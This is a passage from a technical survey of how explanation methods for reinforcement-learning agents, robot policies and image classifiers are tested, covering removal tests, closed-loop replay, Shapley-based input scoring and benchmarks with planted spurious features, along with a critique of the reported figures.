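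Another solution is to train the original model on inputs with missing parts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. During training, a random share of the words in each text, anywhere from none to all, is masked, and the model learns to restore them. The masking doesn't depend on what the words mean, so a text missing its most important words is as normal for this model as one missing any others. A test can then remove a word by replacing it with the mask.

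This addresses the objection better than retraining does, because the tester examines the same model that people use. But only those who train the model can do it, and it doesn't help with existing models. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. These are the developer's own figures. Engineers could likewise train an agent with random parts of its view hidden. The agent might then rely more on memory or duplicate information, so they would have to train the deployed agent this way, not just a test copy.

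### Scores for maps of Atari agents

In their insertion test, Huber and colleagues measured both the chosen action's Q-value and its advantage, which they estimated as the Q-value minus the average Q-value over all actions. They hid pixels in two ways, with black and with random noise, which gave four scores per frame.

Each test started from a completely hidden frame and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame. To give every method a fair chance, Huber and colleagues first tried 4,918 combinations of settings on ten Pac-Man states. For each method, they chose the best combination that took no more than about three seconds per map. They selected for high insertion scores, so the scores reflect each method's performance after tuning for this test, at least in Pac-Man.

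The table gives the average scores for Pac-Man in the journal version of the benchmark by Huber and colleagues, where higher is better. After some methods' names is the colour the method used to hide parts of the frame while drawing its map.

| Method | Q-value, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, black | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (black) | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion (grey) | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
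| SARFA (black) | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA (blur) | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Greydanus and colleagues (blur) | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

When the test replaced pixels with black, occlusion did best for the Q-value and SARFA for the advantage, as their formulas would suggest. But both did worse than a random map when the test used noise instead. Huber and colleagues suspected that the colour was responsible, so they repeated the test with maps made by grey occlusion and by blurring. These maps did well with noise, but with black they did about as well as a random map or worse. Grey occlusion may suit noise because noise averages out to grey.

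No method did well on all four scores. RISE came closest, and in Pac-Man it beat the random map on all four, but it was far behind the best method on most scores. Changing the colour of a patch affected the score more than switching explanation methods did, even though blurring was supposed to avoid this dependence on colour.

In Frostbite and Space Invaders, with noise in the test, the random map had a slightly higher advantage score than every method in the main experiment. In Frostbite it scored 0.40, against 0.38 for the best method. Individual frames had a standard deviation of about 1.2, so the average over 1,000 frames is uncertain by about 0.04, and the result shows only that the methods were no better than random. Grey occlusion and blurred SARFA did beat the random map in both games, scoring 0.66 and 0.73 in Frostbite and 1.04 and 1.02 in Space Invaders.

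In Breakout, unlike in the other games, versions of LIME had the best results on most of the scores, with up to 7.48 for the Q-value with black, against 2.13 for a random map. The scores also varied most in this game, and the 7.48 has a standard deviation of 9.6.

Scores as high as 3 or 7 are odd. Huber and colleagues divided each Q-value by the one for the complete frame, so every curve ends at 1. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, the area under a curve that never rises above its end point is at most 1. A score of 3.08 would then mean that the Q-values for the partly hidden frames averaged about three times the Q-value for the complete frame. Occlusion had found pixels that raise the network's estimate on frames that never occur in the game, and these may not be the pixels behind its estimate for the real frame.

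Huber and colleagues had this problem when they tried to rescale the curves to start at 0 and end at 1. The agents sometimes gave a completely hidden frame a higher value than the original, which inverted the curve. For the advantage, rescaling increased the standard deviation of the scores from at most 1.4 to as much as 165.

They think each method is still useful for answering a more specific question, although none can identify the most relevant region in general. In Pac-Man, the background is black, so blacking out an object removes it from the game. SARFA with black therefore shows which objects mattered to the agent's choice of action, and occlusion with black shows which ones mattered to its estimate of its situation. This reasoning is less convincing for games with a varied background, where a black square is just another object.

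### A method trained for the test

Zuo and colleagues tested VisionMask, their network that learns to produce masks, on agents in six environments. They also tested five other methods, among them Explainer, which trains a similar network but was made for classifiers. Besides deletion and insertion, they measured how often the agent still chose the same action when it saw the frame through the map, with background colours in place of the rest. The results for two of the environments, in percent, are typical:

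| Method | Pac-Man: same action | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion | Highway driving: same action | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 84.5 | 32.7 | 37.7 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 23.6 |
| RISE | 92.6 | 26.2 | 45.7 | 82.5 | 20.0 | 22.1 |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 46.1 | 39.1 | 14.2 | 92.7 | 20.9 | 24.7 |
| SARFA | 42.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 97.6 | 20.4 | 25.6 |
| Explainer | 97.6 | 19.6 | 59.2 | 95.0 | 20.4 | 24.4 |
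| VisionMask | 98.7 | 17.0 | 62.8 | 98.1 | 19.8 | 25.8 |

VisionMask had the best value on all three measures in every environment, except that RISE had a better deletion score in Super Mario Bros (18.9 against 20.4). VisionMask's lead was large in Pac-Man and Super Mario Bros, but in the driving simulator and the shooting game VizDoom, the best methods were within a point of each other on deletion and insertion. The results table includes no measure of uncertainty.

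The same-action figures exaggerate the differences between methods. VisionMask's training rewards keeping the agent's action the same. RISE does well because its maps are nearly uniform, so almost the whole frame stays visible. The blur method and SARFA produce scores that were never meant to be used as a mask. If one pixel has a very high score, the rest of the frame nearly disappears, even if the pixels are ranked correctly. Deletion and insertion use only the ranking, so they are fairer tests.

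SARFA's results in Pac-Man also show why it helps to report both curves. Removing its highest-ranked pixels made the chosen action less likely almost as quickly as removing VisionMask's, but restoring them to an empty frame barely made the action more likely. SARFA had found pixels that the agent needed but that were not enough on their own, as expected from a method that hides one small region at a time.

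The colour used to fill hidden areas also affects the scores. In Super Mario Bros, VisionMask had an insertion score of 67.5 with background colours and 51.7 with black. Black gave the better deletion score, 16.8 against 20.4. Zuo and colleagues chose background colours as the best compromise.

### Equal scores for different explanations

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) studied six kinds of policy that plan delivery routes one customer at a time, under constraints such as vehicle capacity and delivery windows. Each problem had 50 customers. Afifi used three attribution methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT) to score every input of every customer, then altered the inputs of the customer with the highest total score and checked whether the policy chose a different next stop.

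With gradients, this happened in 46% to 52% of the steps, depending on the policy. Averaged over the policies, the three methods differed by no more than two percentage points, but they highlighted different inputs. For the policies with the simplest network, gradients put about 60% of the weight on capacity and demand, while Integrated Gradients put the largest share, over 40%, on delivery windows. DeepLIFT put more on the changing state of the route, such as the capacity left in the vehicle. A dispatcher who asked why the van went to a certain customer next would get a different answer from each method and could not use the deletion scores to choose between them.

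Afifi concludes that equally faithful attributions can give different explanations. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because the deletion test removed customers, while the methods disagreed about constraints. All three methods could pick the same customer because of different constraints and get the same score. To learn which method is right about the constraints, a tester would have to change only the delivery windows, or only the demands, and see which change affects the route.

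The study also includes a version of the weight test that compares effects instead of maps. In the graph-based networks, altering the top customer changed the next stop about four times as often in the trained policy as in a copy with random weights. In the simplest network, it did so only 1.7 times as often (47% against 27%). Afifi infers that part of that network's attribution comes from its architecture, not its training. But a random policy may have only a slight preference between customers, so that almost any alteration changes its choice. Altering a random customer in the trained policy would have been a useful control.

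Afifi also compared four copies of each policy trained from different random starts. The most important customer was the same across copies only about half the time, while the most important type of constraint matched between 63% and almost 99% of the time. An explanation based on constraints may therefore still apply after a policy is retrained when one based on customers does not, but which constraint ranks as most important still depends on the attribution method.

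### Retraining an agent that gathers its own data

Retraining a classifier after removing pixels is straightforward because its training images are fixed. The tester alters each image once and keeps its label. But an agent gathers its training data by playing, so the tester has to choose what to hold fixed.

One could record frames and actions from the original agent, remove the highest-ranked pixels from each frame, and train a new network to predict the actions. This treats the agent as a classifier whose labels are actions. It measures whether the agent's actions can be predicted from the remaining pixels, and only in states the agent reached. It also ignores rewards, so, as with trees that imitate a network, high agreement with the agent doesn't guarantee good play.

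The other possibility is to hide the pixels in the game itself and train a new agent by reinforcement learning. The new agent explores with a different view, visits different states and may learn a different strategy. If a Breakout agent can't see the ball, it might learn to infer the ball's path from the bricks that disappear, or memorise a series of moves. A high return would show that the game is playable without the hidden pixels, but not that the original agent ignored them. A low return might only mean that the new agent never discovered a good strategy, such as digging a tunnel through the bricks.

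The tester also needs a mask for every frame the new agent sees. Many of those frames will be unlike any that the original agent encountered, so its map may be meaningless there. The tester also has to make each map from the complete frame, which lets the mask reveal information about what it hides. If the map always marks the ball, the hole in the new agent's view moves with the ball, and the agent can learn to follow the hole. A grey patch in the shape of a bird helps a classifier in a similar way, but an agent often needs only an object's position.

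The amount of training also grows quickly. Testing five methods at five levels of removal, with five runs per combination to average out random variation, would mean training 125 new agents.

Hiding something that stays in one place, like the delivery robot's battery gauge, avoids the moving hole. A robot retrained without the gauge might still learn to estimate its charge from the distance it has covered. We would learn little from its success about the robot with a gauge, but an engineer could use the result to help decide whether the next model needs one.

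## Removing information and letting the agent play on

In a closed-loop test, the tester removes information from the original agent during a run and measures the effect on the outcome. This avoids retraining the agent.

Suppose a delivery robot picks up a parcel, carries it down a corridor and puts it on a shelf. In one run, a tester blanks the camera for a single frame in the corridor. The steering command changes by 40% of its range and the robot swerves, but it sees the wall on the next frame, steers back and delivers the parcel a second late. In another run, the tester blanks the camera for one frame as the gripper closes. The command changes by only 3%, but the robot now holds the parcel a centimetre off centre. The parcel gradually tilts, and forty steps later it falls at the first bend. A test that measures only the immediate change in action would rank the corridor frame far above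 the gripping frame, although only blanking the gripping frame made the delivery fail.

### Finding the steps that decide the outcome

HIGHLIGHTS uses the agent's own Q-values to pick important moments. Other methods look for the steps that decide the final reward, either in recorded runs or by interfering with new ones.

Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *EDGE*, a method from 2021, use recorded runs. A recurrent network reads the states and actions of an episode. A Gaussian process, which is a statistical model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs, then turns each step into a number f. The predicted final reward is a weighted sum of these numbers:

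w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T

A step's weight is its importance. In the basic version, the weights are the same for every episode, so step 50 of a Pong game is equally important wherever the ball is. To explain a single episode, Guo and colleagues add the steps that correlate strongly with the highest-weighted ones.

Recordings can show which steps predict the result, but not which ones cause it. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE marked the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball. Those steps predict the loss very well, even if the agent was already too far away to save the point. In their survey, Cheng and colleagues add that these methods depend on the quality of the recordings and can explain little about states missing from them.

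Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, interfere with the agent instead. They train a second network that decides at every step whether the agent acts normally or takes a random action. The agent's own weights stay fixed. Training tries to minimise

|η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|

where η is the expected return, while randomizing as many steps as possible. A step's importance is the probability that the second network leaves the agent's action alone. In Pong, random moves cost nothing while the ball flies towards the opponent, but they lose the point when it comes back. Across ten games, the masked agents' average return differed from the original by 5.2% on average and by 15.0% at worst. Two important steps can still cancel out, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. If a random action loses a point at one step and wins a point at another, masking both leaves the return unchanged,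 and both look unimportant.

*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simplified the training by assuming that, in every state, random actions do no better on average than the agent's own. The masked agent then can't beat the original, so training can maximise the masked agent's reward plus a small bonus for every randomised step. This cut training time by 16.8% on average, with similar fidelity scores.

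The assumption is reasonable for a good agent but can fail for a bad one. The HRA agent that walked into a wall in Cliffworld might well have gained from a random move. In the StateMask paper, Cheng and colleagues had already compared their method with one that just maximises the masked agent's reward. They found that the simpler method gave less faithful explanations of poorly trained agents, which are the ones engineers most need to debug.

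### Replaying an episode with random actions

A tester can't check these methods by editing an action in a recording, because every later state would have been different. Guo and colleagues therefore replay the episode:

1. Take the steps that the explanation ranks highest, for example the top 10%, and find the longest unbroken run of steps among them.
2. Repeat the recorded actions up to the start of that run.
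3. Take random actions until the run ends.
4. Let the agent finish the game, and compare the final reward with the original one.

The fidelity score, in the version used for StateMask, is

log(|d| / d_max) − log(l / L)

Here d is the change in final reward, d_max is the largest possible change, l is the number of randomized steps, and L is the episode length. A high score is good. Guo and colleagues used the same formula with the opposite sign, so for EDGE a low score is good.

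In a 200-step episode, ten random actions that turn a certain win into a loss score log 1 − log 0.05, or about 3.0. One random action that changes the reward by a tenth of the maximum also scores 3.0. The score therefore measures the change in reward per randomized step. It can favour a method whose longest unbroken run is short because its top steps are scattered. If the reward doesn't change, the score is undefined. This can easily happen in games with only wins and losses, so averages depend on how the tester treats those episodes. Guo and colleagues suggest that a better test would cover several runs of steps instead of one.

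StateMask had the highest fidelity scores in all ten games. An attack on the agents gives figures that are easier to interpret. Cheng and colleagues forced each agent to take random actions at the 10% of steps that a method ranked highest, and measured the change in its winning rate over 500 games. Besides EDGE, they tested Value-max, which uses the state-value as the importance, and LazyMDP, which uses the gap between the highest Q-value and the average one. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

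| Game | EDGE | Value-max | LazyMDP | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −63.0 | −0.4 | −36.2 | −84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −2.6 | −14.8 | −28.9 | −35.9 |
| Connect 4 | −33.3 | −26.3 | −22.6 | −35.4 |
| DouDizhu | −0.3 | −18.6 | −25.2 | −29.9 |
| StarCraft II | −70.0 | −77.3 | −72.0 | −83.0 |

StateMask's lead is clear in Pong, but in Connect 4 and StarCraft II it is about as large as the variation between repeated experiments. With random actions at 30% of the steps, the StarCraft II agent's winning rate fell by 97 points whichever of the four methods chose the steps. The comparison also lacks a control that attacks randomly chosen steps, and StateMask has an advantage because its training uses the same kind of interference as the test. The results also depend heavily on the set-up. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a game in which one simulated robot tries to run past another, Guo and colleagues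 measured a drop of 35.1 points for EDGE when they attacked 30 steps, against 2.6 points in this comparison.

RICE does include random steps as a control when it tests whether explanations are useful. Cheng and colleagues continued training each agent, starting some episodes from states that an explanation marked as critical. In a driving simulator, the reward rose from 10.3 to 17.0, compared with 11.7 for random states. For an agent that defends a computer network, it rose from −23.6 to −20.0, while random states lowered it to −25.9. In three of the four simulated robot games, critical and random states gave results within 1% of each other. Critical states can therefore help an engineer improve an agent, although good states for further training need not be the ones that decided the original episode.

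### When a random action is the wrong comparison

According to the appendix to RICE, the importance of a step roughly follows the gap between the Q-value of the agent's action and the average Q-value over all actions. For a car on a straight motorway, this gap is large at every step, because a random turn could cause a crash. But no competent driver would consider turning there, so these steps involve no real decision.

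*CARL* (2025) instead resamples the action from those the agent might plausibly have taken. The agent answers questions using a search engine. Of 294 states from 70 tasks, over half were ones where resampling the action had almost no effect on the outcome. In about 10% of the states, the standard deviation of the reward was above 0.4. If the reward is either 0 or 1, the chance of success in those states was between 20% and 80%, so the choice of action could easily decide the result. Resampling can't be used on an agent that always takes the same action in a given state.

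*DiVeR* (2026) needs no extra runs. It samples several possible actions from a robot policy and measures how much their internal representations differ. The representations vary more just before the arm grasps an object than while it moves through free space. However, this measures the policy's uncertainty, which is only a proxy for the consequences of its actions. The score would be high when the policy is choosing between two equally good grips, and low when it always makes the same fatal mistake.

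*MAGIC-MASK* (2025) applies the idea of critical steps to groups of agents. Each agent shares the critical states it finds so that the others spend less time exploring similar ones.

### Replacing a robot's inputs phase by phase

Random actions can show when a decision mattered, but not which information it depended on. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) tests both at once. It studies OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot arm movements, on 30 simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark.

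The policy has four inputs: images from a camera facing the scene, images from a camera on the robot's wrist, the arm's measured position, and the instruction. Kim and Park record one successful run of each task and divide it into three to six phases wherever the arm's movements change markedly. The policy plans eight actions at a time, so they shift each boundary to the nearest moment when the policy receives new input. Each block is one input during one phase, so a task with five phases has 20 blocks.

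To remove a block, Kim and Park replace its input throughout its phase. They use an average image for a camera's view, an average reading for the arm's position, and an empty text for the instruction. They then rerun the whole task from the same starting state. If the arm goes off course, the remaining inputs show the scene from its new position, and the policy can respond to its own mistake. They score each block by its Shapley value, which divides the probability of finishing the task among the blocks, and estimate these values from 128 random orderings of the blocks.

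In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed from one phase to the next. In tasks that differed in their goal, for example, the instruction mattered most at the beginning, and the wrist camera and the arm's position became more important later. A single score for each input over the whole run would not show these changes.

For the deletion test, Kim and Park replaced the one to five highest-ranked blocks and measured how much the success rate fell. High scores are therefore good here, unlike in the deletion tests on Atari frames. For the insertion test, they kept only the highest-ranked blocks and measured how much success remained. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals:

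| How the blocks were ranked | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| IMPACT-VLA | 0.810 [0.746, 0.861] | 0.104 [0.050, 0.163] |
| Shapley values within each phase | 0.796 [0.743, 0.846] | 0.082 [0.035, 0.144] |
| Removing one block at a time | 0.780 [0.697, 0.851] | 0.017 [0.002, 0.035] |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 [0.548, 0.777] | 0.030 [0.002, 0.062] |
| Random order | 0.278 [0.228, 0.325] | 0.005 [0.001, 0.009] |

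IMPACT-VLA did better than the ranking by immediate change in the action. The two deletion intervals overlap, but the comparison within each task shows a clear difference. This is partly expected, because a ranking made from success rates should do well on a test of success rates. The result does show that the immediate change in the action is not a full substitute for success rates, although ranking by it was far better than ranking at random.

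The second and third rankings in the table also let the robot finish the task, and IMPACT-VLA was not clearly better than either on deletion. Most of its advantage on deletion therefore seems to come from letting the policy play on rather than from the more elaborate division of credit. On insertion, IMPACT-VLA did beat removing one block at a time.

All the insertion scores were low, probably because the robot needs information in every phase. A classifier may recognise a dog from its face alone, but a robot that can see only while it grasps won't reach the object. Five blocks over five phases give the robot only one input per phase on average.

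Kim and Park also used grey images, blurred images and noise as replacements, and the choice mattered less than in the Atari tests. The three highest-ranked blocks overlapped by 86% to 93% between any two kinds of replacement, although the sizes of the scores changed more. Kim and Park ran the deletion and insertion tests only with the average inputs.

### Recovering the path or recovering the task

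When an early input is missing, a later one may make up for it. Kim and Park distinguish two ways in which this can happen. In behavioural recovery, the arm strays from the path of the original run and then returns towards it because of the later input. In functional recovery, the later input helps the robot complete the task, and helps more than it would have if nothing had been missing. They calculate the functional effect as

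[V(early missing) − V(both missing)] − [V(nothing missing) − V(later missing)]

where V is the success rate. Suppose a robot succeeds 95% of the time with all its inputs, 90% without the wrist camera during the grasp, 85% without the scene camera during the approach, and 40% without either. The wrist camera is then worth 45 points if the scene camera was missing, but only 5 points otherwise. The functional effect is 40 points.

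Kim and Park measured recovery in pairs of blocks that had seemed complementary (worth more together), redundant (able to stand in for each other) or unrelated in earlier runs:

| | Complementary | Redundant | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural recovery | 20.0% | 22.9% | 50.0% |
| Functional recovery | 6.0% | 81.3% | 18.8% |
| Both | 2.0% | 18.8% | 6.3% |

A return to the original path is poor evidence of compensation, since it was most common in the unrelated pairs. The robot can also succeed without returning to that path. This functional recovery without behavioural recovery occurred 62.5% of the time in the redundant group, and a test that only compared paths would count those runs as failures to recover. Kim and Park's path comparison might also miss some real returns, because it compares the arm's positions at the same time step, so an arm that follows the right path two seconds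 late appears to be off course.

The 81.3% largely follows from how Kim and Park define redundancy. They call a pair redundant if the later input is worth more when the early one is missing, and functional recovery measures nearly the same thing. They don't treat this result as an independent finding. The same problem affects their claim that later inputs became about 3.3 times as valuable after the loss of an early one, because they calculated it only for pairs that already showed this pattern. Better evidence comes from fresh runs on 38 redundant pairs, where the effect was still present on average but was small and less consistent from pair to pair.

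These results come from one policy in one simulated benchmark, with one successful reference run per task. They can't show which inputs a robot relied on in a failed run. The study also doesn't establish that the policy learned from rewards, so its findings concern sequential control and may not hold for agents trained by reinforcement learning.

### The cost of playing on

With 128 orderings, a task with 20 blocks takes 128 × 21 = 2,688 runs. All 30 tasks together take 77,568 runs for each kind of replacement. At half a minute per run, a physical robot would take about 22 hours to complete the runs for one five-phase task, not counting the time needed to put the objects back between runs.

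Removing one block at a time requires only 21 conditions, but chance affects every run, so each condition needs repeating. Telling a success rate of 80% from one of 90% with reasonable confidence takes about 100 runs per condition, or 2,100 in total. A few runs per condition are enough to find the inputs whose removal makes the robot fail almost every time.

These tests also need an environment that the tester can reset. Cheng and colleagues note in the RICE paper that, outside a simulator, repeating the same actions may not lead back to the same state. Random actions could also be dangerous there. In a simulator, the results depend on its accuracy. If simulated parcels slip more easily than real ones, the gripping frame will seem more important than it is.

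Tests on single actions have neither problem, because they need only recorded inputs and the agent's network. An engineer could use them to choose which inputs to test in a smaller number of complete runs. But choosing only the inputs with the largest immediate effect would leave out moments like the 3% change in the robot's grip, so some of the complete runs should test inputs that barely affect the next action.

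## Tests in which the right answer is known

When an explanation does badly on a removal test, either the explanation or the test may be at fault. To find out which, researchers can train a model that has to rely on a feature they choose, then check whether the explanation identifies that feature.

Most of these tests imitate shortcuts that models pick up by accident. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine a cancer classifier trained on X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre. The cancer centre prints a timestamp in the corner of its images. More of its patients have cancer, so the classifier may learn to predict cancer from the timestamp. An engineer who suspects this can erase the timestamp and see whether the prediction changes. But nobody can list every possible shortcut, so engineers inspect saliency maps,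 hoping to notice the ones they hadn't thought of.

### Planting features in photographs

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They combined each of 10 kinds of object with each of 10 kinds of scene, for a total of 100,000 images. They trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the object classifier's accuracy fell from 91% to about 10%, no better than guessing, while the scene classifier's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. An attribution map should therefore be brighter on the dog for the object classifier than for the scene classifier.

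This design doesn't determine how bright the dog should be, only how its brightness should compare between models or images. Yang and Kim calculate three scores from such comparisons:

- **Model contrast** is the object's average attribution in the object classifier minus its average attribution in the scene classifier.
- **Input dependence** is the share of images in which the scene classifier's map gives the pasted object less attribution than the piece of scene it covers. A random choice of region scores about 50%.
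- **Input independence** measures how often a region's attribution changes by less than 10% when Yang and Kim add a dog-like pattern there. They adjust the pattern until it has almost no effect on the network's outputs.

GradCAM did well on model contrast, input dependence and input independence. Plain gradients did well on the last two but had low model contrast. Most of the other methods gave the dog-like pattern much more attribution in over 80% of the images, although it barely changed the outputs. A map that highlights the pattern can still be right, because the pattern may contain evidence for and against a label that cancels out and leaves the outputs unchanged. Yang and Kim expect a method that fails such an easy test to fail harder ones too, but they do not claim that one that passes will work on ordinary photographs.

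In another experiment, Yang and Kim trained scene classifiers on images in which only some kinds of scene contained dogs. If only bamboo forests contain dogs, a dog is a very good clue that the scene is a bamboo forest. Zhou and colleagues object that the classifier could still recognise a bamboo forest from the bamboo alone. Yang and Kim had checked for this by removing the dogs, and accuracy on bamboo forests fell from 97% to 78%. When seven or more of the ten kinds of scene contained dogs, removing them hardly changed this accuracy. The first classifier therefore used both the dog and the bamboo, but nobody knows how much it relied on each.

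Zhou and colleagues remove this uncertainty by changing the labels:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species and replace the labels with random ones.
2. Add an artefact, such as a watermark, to every image whose new label is positive.
3. Train a classifier on the result.

The birds now carry no information about the labels, so a classifier that ignores the watermark will be right only about half the time. If its accuracy is above 95%, nearly all of that must come from the watermark. The attribution should then lie almost entirely in the region F where the artefact can appear, and Zhou and colleagues measure its share:

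Attr% = Σ |sᵢ| over F / Σ |sᵢ| over the whole image

where sᵢ is the score of pixel i. They trained 100 classifiers with five kinds of artefact: watermarks, blurring, pixel noise, and changes in brightness or hue. Seventy of the classifiers were more than 95% accurate. None of the five attribution methods consistently gave a share close to 100% for these. SHAP did best, with an average of 69%, but the artefacts covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have scored 40%.

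The region F has to include places where an artefact is missing. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A classifier can label an image negative because there is no watermark at the top, and a correct map would then highlight the top of the image. Zhou and colleagues found that the maps were often better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence. This could also matter for agents, since a driving agent may turn because the other lane is empty.

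Zhou and colleagues also kept some of the information in the original labels. If a share r of the labels stays correct, a classifier that sees only the bird can be right at most a fraction r of the time. One that sees the artefact can be right every time, and one that sees neither is right half the time. The Shapley value of the artefact, as a share of the total, is then at least

1.5 − r

With r = 0.8, the artefact should get at least 70% of the credit. SHAP maps followed this pattern for watermarks but not for the other artefacts. Zhou and colleagues find this concerning because SHAP approximates Shapley values. However, their formula divides up the classifier's accuracy, while SHAP divides up the classifier's output on one image. The two results need not agree, just as an agent's return and its predicted return can have different explanations.

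### Signals that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, placed every bird in their training images in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting classifier was 97% accurate on backgrounds with no animal in them. They concluded that a correct map should give all the relevance to the background. But when Zhou and colleagues trained a model on these images, it also did well on the animals alone. The original classifier may therefore have used the animals too, in which case the map that Adebayo and colleagues treated as correct was wrong.

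For most methods, the similarity (SSIM) between the maps and this ideal was between 0.44 and 0.70. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with a second ideal, made from the map of the same background without the animal, and every method scored at least 0.78. The second comparison mostly tests consistency, because a method that draws the wrong map of a background will still score very well if it draws the same map when a dog stands in front of it.

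Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers and rated how likely they were to recommend selling a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They saw the images, the predictions and one kind of saliency map. The median ratings for a normal classifier were 4 with plain gradients, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For the classifier that relied on backgrounds, they were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that its maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. They more firmly rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

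In these experiments the signal was large and easy to see. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user doesn't know which signal to look for, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of images in sets of hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs. To check whether a model relied on the signal, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes. They called the model spurious if more than 85% of its answers switched to the class the signal was planted in, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for each of the signals.

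If the user suspects the tag, the natural thing to do is to draw a map for an image that contains it. The table shows how similar such maps were to a mask that marked only the tag:

| Method | Bone age: spurious model | Bone age: normal model | Dog breeds: spurious model | Dog breeds: normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
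| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All the methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the model did not. For dog breeds, the highlights for the two kinds of model were almost impossible to tell apart. Plain gradients matched the tag better for the normal model than for the one that relied on it. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it.

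If the user doesn't suspect the tag, the images they inspect may not contain it, in which case the maps can't highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of spurious and normal models on such images. For bone age, the similarity was 0.75 with guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 with the other methods, so most of the maps differed. This difference is little help to an engineer who has only one model and doesn't know what a normal model's map would look like. The methods did badly with the blurred background even when the user knew about it.

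Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Some were told about possible spurious signals and others were not. Besides SmoothGrad maps, the study included a list of the training images that most influenced a prediction, and TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. The table gives the median willingness to recommend a spurious model, on the same scale from 1 to 5:

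| Explanation | Not told about signals | Told about signals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had TCAV and knew about the signals rejected the model. SmoothGrad maps made people somewhat more doubtful, but a warning did not make the maps more useful. The evidence that the usefulness of maps depends on prior suspicion therefore comes mainly from the comparison of maps, where someone had to pick an image containing the tag.

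Someone who already suspects a tag can more simply add it to some images and count how many predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues used this method to confirm that their models relied on spurious signals, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct query. Maps would be most useful for finding signals that nobody suspects, but they did worst at that task.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, in response to Adebayo and colleagues, that some explanations may detect unknown signals after all. Its measure applies to every type of explanation, so researchers can compare a heatmap with, for example, a list of training images.

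Researchers can also use planted signals to check other tests. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) introduced new tests of faithfulness and tried them on a model with a known spurious correlation. A smoothed variant of Integrated Gradients did better than the original on the new tests and was also the most promising method for finding the planted correlation. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses entirely synthetic settings, which leave less doubt about the right answer than real photographs do, though they may look primitive in comparison.

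Before interpreting a real model, Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", which means training a model that must use a known feature and checking whether the chosen method highlights it. This requires one extra training run. It would have revealed the problem to people using the methods that missed the planted artefacts, although a method that finds a watermark may still miss a blur.

### Agents that could read the answer off the screen

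Greydanus and colleagues added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame in three Atari games. The pixels showed the action that a strong expert agent was most likely to choose. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's actions from these frames, and trained control agents in the same way but with random hint pixels. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play.

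The saliency maps of agents with real hints were bright on the hint pixels, while those of the control agents marked features of the game. Both groups had the same kind of pixels on the screen, so a method that highlighted any unusual row of dots would have done so for both.

However, these agents learned by imitation, with the expert's actions as labels, so this is closer to a test of classifiers than of reinforcement learning. The right answer is also less certain than for the relabelled birds, because the rest of the frame still contained enough information to play well. In some frames, the maps marked both the hint pixels and the ball. Scrambling the hints during a game would have shown how much the agents depended on them.

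Greydanus and colleagues also asked 31 students to watch one agent of each kind play Breakout, first without maps and then with them. Without the maps, 15 students thought the agent with real hints had the more robust strategy, and 11 chose the control agent. With the maps, 8 chose the agent with hints and 18 chose the control agent. Five couldn't tell in either case. Before seeing the maps, 68% of the students thought the agent with hints relied mainly on the ball, and afterward the same percentage named the hint pixels.

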